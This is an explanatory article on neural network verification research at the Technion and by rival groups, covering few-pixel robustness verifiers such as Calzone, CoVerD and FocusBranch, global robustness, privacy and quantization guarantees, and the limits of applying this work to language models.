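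## Verification research at the Technion

The verifiers from Zurich mainly handle neighbourhoods in which many pixels change slightly. Drachsler-Cohen's group at the Technion took up two harder kinds of property. She and Yuval Shapira study changes of any size to a few pixels, while her work with Anan Kabaha covers properties that must hold for every possible input.

### Few-pixel changes

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so an attacker who may change five of them can choose from about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels. A verifier that took a millisecond to check each set would need 77 years for one image. Covering all the sets with a single box, which gives each pixel a range of values, doesn't work either. Any pixel might be among the five, so the box has to let every pixel take every value. The box then contains every possible image, and the verifier could prove robustness only if the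 classifier put all images in the same class, which no useful classifier does.

Shapira, Eran Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented a way around this at SPLASH (2023). Their verifier, Calzone, uses sets of more than five pixels. For each set, it tries to prove that the image's class stays the same whatever values those pixels take, with the rest of the image fixed. If the proof succeeds, it also holds for every choice of five pixels from that set. Together, the sets must contain every possible choice of five pixels in the image, forming what is called a covering design. For example, if an attacker can choose two pixels in an image of four, a, b, c and d, there are six possible pairs, and the three sets abc, abd and bcd contain all of them.

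The saving is much larger on a real image. A set of 80 pixels contains about 24 million groups of five, so roughly 101,000 such sets would cover every group of five in the image if no group appeared in two sets, but the sets in real coverings overlap, so more are needed.

Larger sets mean fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival verifier, explains how Calzone handles this trade-off. Calzone first tries sample sets of each size, records how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes, and calculates which sizes should minimize the total time. If the proof for a set fails, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones and tries again. If the proof fails even for a set of exactly five pixels, a slower exact solver either completes it or finds an adversarial example, so Calzone is both sound and complete.

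Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) introduced its successor, CoVerD, in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*. CoVerD can use coverings whose sets differ in size, which gives it more coverings to choose from. Building every candidate to compare them would take too long, so CoVerD uses formulas for the mean and variance of the set sizes to predict how long each covering would take to check. It then builds only the one it predicts will be fastest, producing the sets as it needs them.

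### The convex hull

When CoVerD checked a set of 80 pixels, it still allowed for changes to all 80, although the attacker could change only five. This is because the fast verifier it runs on each set encloses the possible images in a convex shape, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A few-pixel neighbourhood is not convex. For example, if two pixels both have the value 0 and can range from −1 to 1, and an attacker may change only one of them, the possible images form a plus sign. The smallest convex shape around it, its convex hull, is a diamond.

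Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the convex hull for any number of pixels. They measure how far each pixel has moved as a share of the distance to its limit in that direction. A pixel that rises from 0.2 to 0.6, with a limit of 1, has moved by 0.5. If δᵢ is this share for pixel i, and the attacker may change t of k pixels, the hull consists of all images in the box for which

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ ≤ t

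Without the box, this inequality describes a stretched version of an L1 ball, which limits the total change across all pixels. The hull is the part of this stretched ball that lies inside the box.

To use the hull, a verifier must compute the lowest and highest values that a weighted sum of pixels can reach in it. To find the lowest, it calculates how much each pixel could reduce the sum and subtracts the t largest reductions. In one of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's examples, three pixels have the values −0.3, 0 and 0.65, each can range from −1 to 1, and t is 2. The sum 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ starts at 3.95, and the pixels can reduce it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively.

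| Shape | What the verifier subtracts | Lowest value of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Box | all three reductions | −12 |
| L1-like shape | twice the largest reduction | −19.15 |
| Convex hull | the two largest reductions | −10.6 |

The sum is one step in a small network, and the aim is to prove that the network's output never falls below 0. The lower limit on the output is −1 with the box and 0.05 with the hull, so only the hull proves the property. The L1-like shape also fails, although with many pixels its volume is almost the same as the hull's. Its sharp corners extend far beyond the box, and a weighted sum reaches its extremes at corners. In tests with t above 4, the L1-like shape did worse than even the box, whose volume is far larger.

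In 2020, two groups proposed adding up the t largest contributions for images with one brightness value per pixel, between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later extended this method to colour images and other ranges, and showed that it gives the exact limits over the hull.

The method is weak when a verifier applies it to a whole image at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this by letting one pixel change in images that Calzone had already proved robust. Each of five MNIST networks had 93 to 97 such images, and the method proved between 0 and 94 of them robust. On three networks for clothing images and colour photographs, it proved none of 219. It works much better inside CoVerD, where the sets have at most 200 pixels. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, it made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The proofs still required heavy computation, and the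 researchers used eight GPUs and allowed up to five hours per image.

### Rivals and users in 2026

In November 2026, Deng and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada improved on this result with FocusBranch. CoVerD requires all the changed pixels to lie in the set it is checking, but FocusBranch can also use sets that contain only some of them, for example at least two of the five, while the others may be anywhere in the image. It estimates from samples which requirement will lead to the fastest proof. CoVerD with the hull method is the special case of FocusBranch in which the set must contain all five.

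The table shows Deng and colleagues' results, summed over eleven networks that classify digits or clothing. They excluded images for which they already knew a successful attack.

| Pixels changed | Images to verify | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the hull method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

At five pixels, the original CoVerD proved only 100 of the 740, while the version with the hull method proved 375. Because these results come from a competing group, they are independent evidence that the hull method helps. The comparison is probably somewhat harsh on both versions, because Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 minutes. FocusBranch also had its largest lead on fully connected networks, where it proved 367 images and the newer CoVerD proved 179, and Deng and colleagues had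 trained five of those six networks themselves to resist few-pixel attacks. On the five convolutional networks, which came from CoVerD's own experiments, FocusBranch proved 274 images and the newer CoVerD proved 196.

The eleven networks had between 384 and 4,504 neurons. Deng and colleagues also tested a network with 34,688 neurons, but only with three changed pixels and ten images. The network classified nine of the images correctly, and FocusBranch proved robustness for eight of them, taking 13 minutes each on average.

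Other researchers have begun to build on Calzone and CoVerD. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, Das, Ugare and colleagues call the two systems state of the art and credit them with making few-pixel verification increasingly practical. They also cite the convex hull result as a further advance, though they did not use it in their experiments. They study proof sharing, in which a verifier stores a region of values at some layer of the network for which it has already proved the property. If the shape for a later proof falls inside that region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

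Calzone and CoVerD are a demanding test for this idea because they generate many varied proof tasks. Das and colleagues took 750,000 tasks per network from each system, for attacks on three pixels. An existing method of proof sharing, which always uses the same two layers, made verification up to 14 percent slower on some networks because checking the stored regions took more time than it saved. FastCert, the system Das and colleagues developed, tries 200 sample tasks per image to decide whether and where sharing is worthwhile. It was 1.13 times faster than the existing method on average, and up to 2.10 times faster than verification without sharing. These figures exclude the time taken by the exact solver that Calzone and CoVerD fall back on, so the speedup for a complete proof may be smaller.

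### From single images to all inputs

All these proofs concern one image at a time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen check a whole test set faster with BaVerLy, which verifies small batches of images together. It analyses each image's neighbourhood separately through the first layers and joins them at a deeper layer, where the network's representations of images in the same class tend to be more similar. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes the image that seems to be the cause and continues with the rest. It was 2.3 times faster on average than checking images one by one, and up to 4.1 times faster, cutting one analysis from 24 hours to 6. The Technion publication list also includes work by Julian Mour and Drachsler-Cohen on verifying multi-label classifiers, which can assign several classes to one image.

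In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen consider all possible images, not just those in a test set. They require robustness only for images that the network classifies with enough confidence, because any useful classifier has some images so close to the border between two classes that a tiny change alters their class. They define confidence as the score of the chosen class minus the highest other score. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class and a kind of change if every input that it puts in that class with a confidence of at least δ stays there after every such change. They aim to find the smallest δ for which this is true.

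In the toy four-pixel classifier, the score for "bottom" counts the lower right pixel three times. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1, the lead of "top" can shrink by at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Any image with a lead above 0.6 is therefore safe, even if nobody has tested it. The image in the original example had a lead of 0.8, so it is safe.

Real networks have no such simple sum. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, treats the problem as an optimization problem. It looks for the most confident classification, among all images and all allowed changes, that a change can still overturn. The pixels and the size of the change are the unknowns, and the network's computations are the constraints. VHAGaR uses mixed-integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. These can represent either-or choices, such as whether a ReLU neuron's input is positive.

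VHAGaR computes a lower and an upper limit on δ. If it finds a change that overturns a classification with a confidence of 5, δ must be greater than 5. If the solver proves that no change can overturn a classification with a confidence above 8, δ need not be greater than 8. Users can stop the search at any time and still have two valid limits. To speed up the search, VHAGaR first runs an attack that looks for both vulnerable images and harmful changes, which quickly raises the lower limit. It also identifies how neurons' values depend on each other or on the change, so the solver can skip impossible combinations.

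When given three hours, VHAGaR left an average gap of 1.9 between its upper and lower limits, against 154.7 for Marabou, an established verifier. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times faster than Marabou, and 78.6 times faster than a version of itself without the shortcuts. In one test, the attacker blacked out a 3 × 3 square at the centre of an image, and the verifiers had to find how confident a digit classifier must be in a "2" for the change never to turn it into a "3". VHAGaR found the exact answer, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6. Estimates from sample images were only about a third of the true value, so a designer who relied on them would trust many classifications that the attack can overturn.

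The guarantee covers only the kind of change the user specifies. VHAGaR supports small changes to all pixels and six other kinds, including changes in brightness and shifts of the image. "All inputs" includes meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of real images. The δ that VHAGaR finds may therefore be higher than real images require. If it is higher than the network's confidence in most real images, the guarantee will rarely apply.

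### Privacy and quantization

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen have since applied the same approach to privacy and quantization consistency. Drachsler-Cohen groups these two properties with robustness in *Enhancing the Safety of Neural Networks via Verification of Global Properties*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford. For each property, verification shows where a trained network needs repair, so that the repair can leave most of its predictions unchanged. All three also involve a comparison across all inputs, between an image and its altered version for robustness and between different versions of the network for privacy and quantization.

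The privacy work concerns what a classifier's answers reveal about its training data. In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) consider users who see only the predicted class, not the scores. They guarantee individual differential privacy, a variant that covers only the actual training set. Their system, LUCID, compares the classifier with versions each trained without a different data point, a total of 1,001 classifiers for 1,000 data points.

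If all of them give an input the same class, the answer reveals nothing about any individual data point. Only the answers for other inputs need random noise, which limits the loss of accuracy. Two standard methods, DP-SGD and ALIBI, add noise during training instead, which can affect every answer. Their privacy guarantee is also stronger, because ordinary differential privacy must hold for every possible training set, so a comparison of accuracy alone would favour LUCID. The networks in the LUCID experiments were small by the standards of local verifiers, but similar in size to those in earlier work on the same data.

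Quantization makes a network more efficient by storing its numbers with fewer digits. The rounding can change the class of some inputs, even if average accuracy hardly falls. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (2025) is about how to guarantee the original network's classifications despite this rounding. Suppose a verifier proves that rounding never changes the network's confidence, meaning the lead of one class over another, by more than 0.1. Every classification with a lead above 0.1 then matches the original's, and the original network can classify the remaining inputs. This system is exactly as accurate as the original but needs extra computation for those inputs.

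In the Oxford abstract, Drachsler-Cohen describes the changes to a model's predictions as minimal but gives no figures. She calls combining high accuracy with strong global guarantees an open challenge.

### The competition and language models

Researchers in this field usually choose their own networks, hardware and time limits, which makes results hard to compare. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, is meant to solve this problem. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organizers ran all the verifiers on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. The few-pixel results above come from less controlled comparisons. For example, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allowed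 CoVerD ten times as long per image as Deng and colleagues did, and the two groups used different GPUs.

Applying this work to language models would be a much larger step. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that their theorem also applies to text classifiers, where an attacker replaces up to t words instead of t pixels. But they tested it only on images, as did Deng and colleagues and Das and colleagues. A chatbot can also write almost anything, instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers as a text classifier does. Today's large language models have billions of parameters, while the networks in the few-pixel experiments had at most tens of thousands of neurons.

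The theory also has limits. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), cover transformers, the design behind most language models, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Whether a recurrent network accepts any input at all is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Bollig also points out that a proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a dog, so verifiers prove robustness instead of correctness. A truthful or harmless answer from a chatbot is just as hard to define.
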